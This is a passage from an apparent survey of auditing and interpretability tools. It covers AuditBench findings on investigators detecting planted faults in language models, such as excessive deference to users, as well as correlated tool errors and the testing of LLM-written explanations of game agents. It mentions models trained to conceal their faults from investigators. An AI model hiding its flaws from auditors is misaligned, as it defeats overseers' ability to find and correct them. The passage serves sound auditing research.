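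### A good tool in an investigator's hands

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools didn't help the investigator even though their output contained useful evidence. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it: the investigator used the tool too little, couldn't tell useful output from noise, or saw the evidence but didn't turn it into the right hypothesis. So a tool's score on its own doesn't show that the tool belongs in a combination.

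Adding a tool can make an investigator miss behaviour it would otherwise have found. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator identified models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without the transcripts. But it identified the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 without the transcripts. It could still chat with the model as before, so the transcripts probably distracted it.

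This suggests using the two set-ups separately and pooling the guesses. For a fair comparison, the alternative must cost as much, which here means using one set-up twice. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed on every model with the same behaviour, the chances that at least one of two attempts succeeds are:

| Two attempts | Deference to users | Animal welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
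| Chat only, twice | 46% | 99.6% | 73% |
| With transcripts, twice | 87% | 82% | 85% |
| One of each | 74% | 97% | 85% |

A mix of one chat-only attempt and one with transcripts does much better than two chat-only attempts, but hardly better than two with transcripts. Its main advantage is that it doesn't do badly on either behaviour, which matters to an auditor who doesn't know in advance what the fault is.

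AuditBench added special tools one at a time, so it doesn't show whether any two of them work well together. The group also developed its tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the counts for these two behaviours include some of those models.

### What carries over to agents in games

The design is easier to apply to game-playing agents than the ranking of the tools is. Greydanus's group had already planted a fault in Atari agents with hint pixels, and a larger collection could include agents trained with flawed rewards or on levels that contain a misleading regularity. It should include several kinds of fault, because the AuditBench results show how much a tool's success can depend on how the experimenter planted the fault.

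The three most successful tools make a model write revealing text, but a Breakout agent outputs only moves. Researchers could still adapt the use of many varied prompts by starting the game from many varied states and recording what the agent does. It is unknown whether this would give a similar gain.

The weak results for tools that use internal activations may not carry over to game-playing agents. An investigator can get a language model to describe its own behaviour, which is a powerful alternative to examining its internals. Nobody can question a Breakout agent this way, so there are fewer alternatives to internal tools. Game-playing agents also aren't usually trained to conceal their faults, whereas such training made many of the AuditBench models hard to investigate.

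### Why agreement between tools can mislead

People often take agreement between two tools as confirmation, but its value depends on whether the tools make the same mistakes. Suppose each tool answers a yes-or-no question about an agent and is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If they always err together, both are wrong in 20%. In general, with error rate *e* and a correlation ρ between the errors,

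$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e)$$

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Tools agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

In the bottom row the tools never disagree, which looks reassuring, but the second tool adds no information at all.

Tools that share an assumption tend to fail in the same cases. Blur maps, object masking and SARFA usually hide something in the current frame only, so all three can miss information a recurrent agent has kept from earlier frames. The tools in the user studies (HIGHLIGHTS, reward bars and saliency maps) all depend on the agent's Q-values, which are its predictions of future reward, so they all reproduce any errors in those predictions.

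The tank agent from Anderson's experiment is an example. It learned its predictions while still making random exploratory moves, some of which hit its own side. After training it stopped making random moves, and it seemed never to attack its own side if it had another option, but its network still predicted the penalties. The reward bars displayed these predictions correctly, and the saliency maps showed which objects affected them. A user could have concluded from both tools that the agent was likely to attack its own side. Watching it play would have corrected this, because the record of its moves doesn't depend on its predictions.

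An answer key can share an error with the tool it is meant to test. In their Ms. Pac-Man study, Septon's group determined each agent's preferences by observing its actions and Q-values. The bars display those Q-values, so an error in the Q-values could have affected both the bars and the answers that counted as correct.

Planted faults can be used to estimate the correlation between two tools' errors. Suppose each tool misses the fault in 10 of 50 agents. If their errors were independent, both would miss it in about two agents. If both miss it in eight, the chance that both are wrong is 16%, and solving the formula for ρ gives (0.16 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.75. Either tool might then work better in combination with a less accurate tool whose errors are more independent of its own.

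### Checking explanations written by a language model

Some recent systems have a language model choose the tools, read their output and write an explanation for the user. This removes much of the effort that burdened Anderson's participants. But if the tools' output is misleading, the language model may write a convincing but wrong explanation.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested a remedy on three agents that play Crafter. One agent seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. The language model has four tools: SHAP scores, HIGHLIGHTS summaries, a search for changes to a state that would alter the agent's action, and an editor that changes a state and reports what the agent then does. Its draft explanation passes through a check before the user sees it:

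1. The language model splits the draft into separate claims, such as "the agent made a stone pickaxe because it was after iron".
2. It notes what supports each claim and marks those that depend only on SHAP, HIGHLIGHTS or its own background knowledge.
3. For each marked claim, it plans up to three tests with the other two tools, which run the agent itself. Here it might remove the iron and see whether the agent still makes the pickaxe.
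4. It keeps the claims that the tests support, removes or rewrites those that they contradict, and leaves out or qualifies the rest.

Kim's group scored each explanation by having a language model use it to predict the agent's action in five edited states, then running the agent in those states to check the predictions. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 41 scenarios and three runs.

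| Explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs shown without a written explanation | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model with tools, no check | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Language model asked to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Language model with claims tested on the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Giving a language model the tools made the explanation much more fluent but no more accurate. Asking the model to reconsider didn't improve accuracy either. A model that reviews its own draft probably still has the misconceptions it had when writing, so its approval is weak evidence. Accuracy improved when claims could be tested against the agent's behaviour.

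Even the best explanations led to wrong predictions more than half the time. As Kim and colleagues point out, explanations with simple claims may also lead to easier tests, because the scoring model bases its predictions on the explanation. The check and the score also share an assumption, since both involve editing a single state and observing the agent's next action. An explanation that is right about the next action but wrong about the following hundred steps could pass both.
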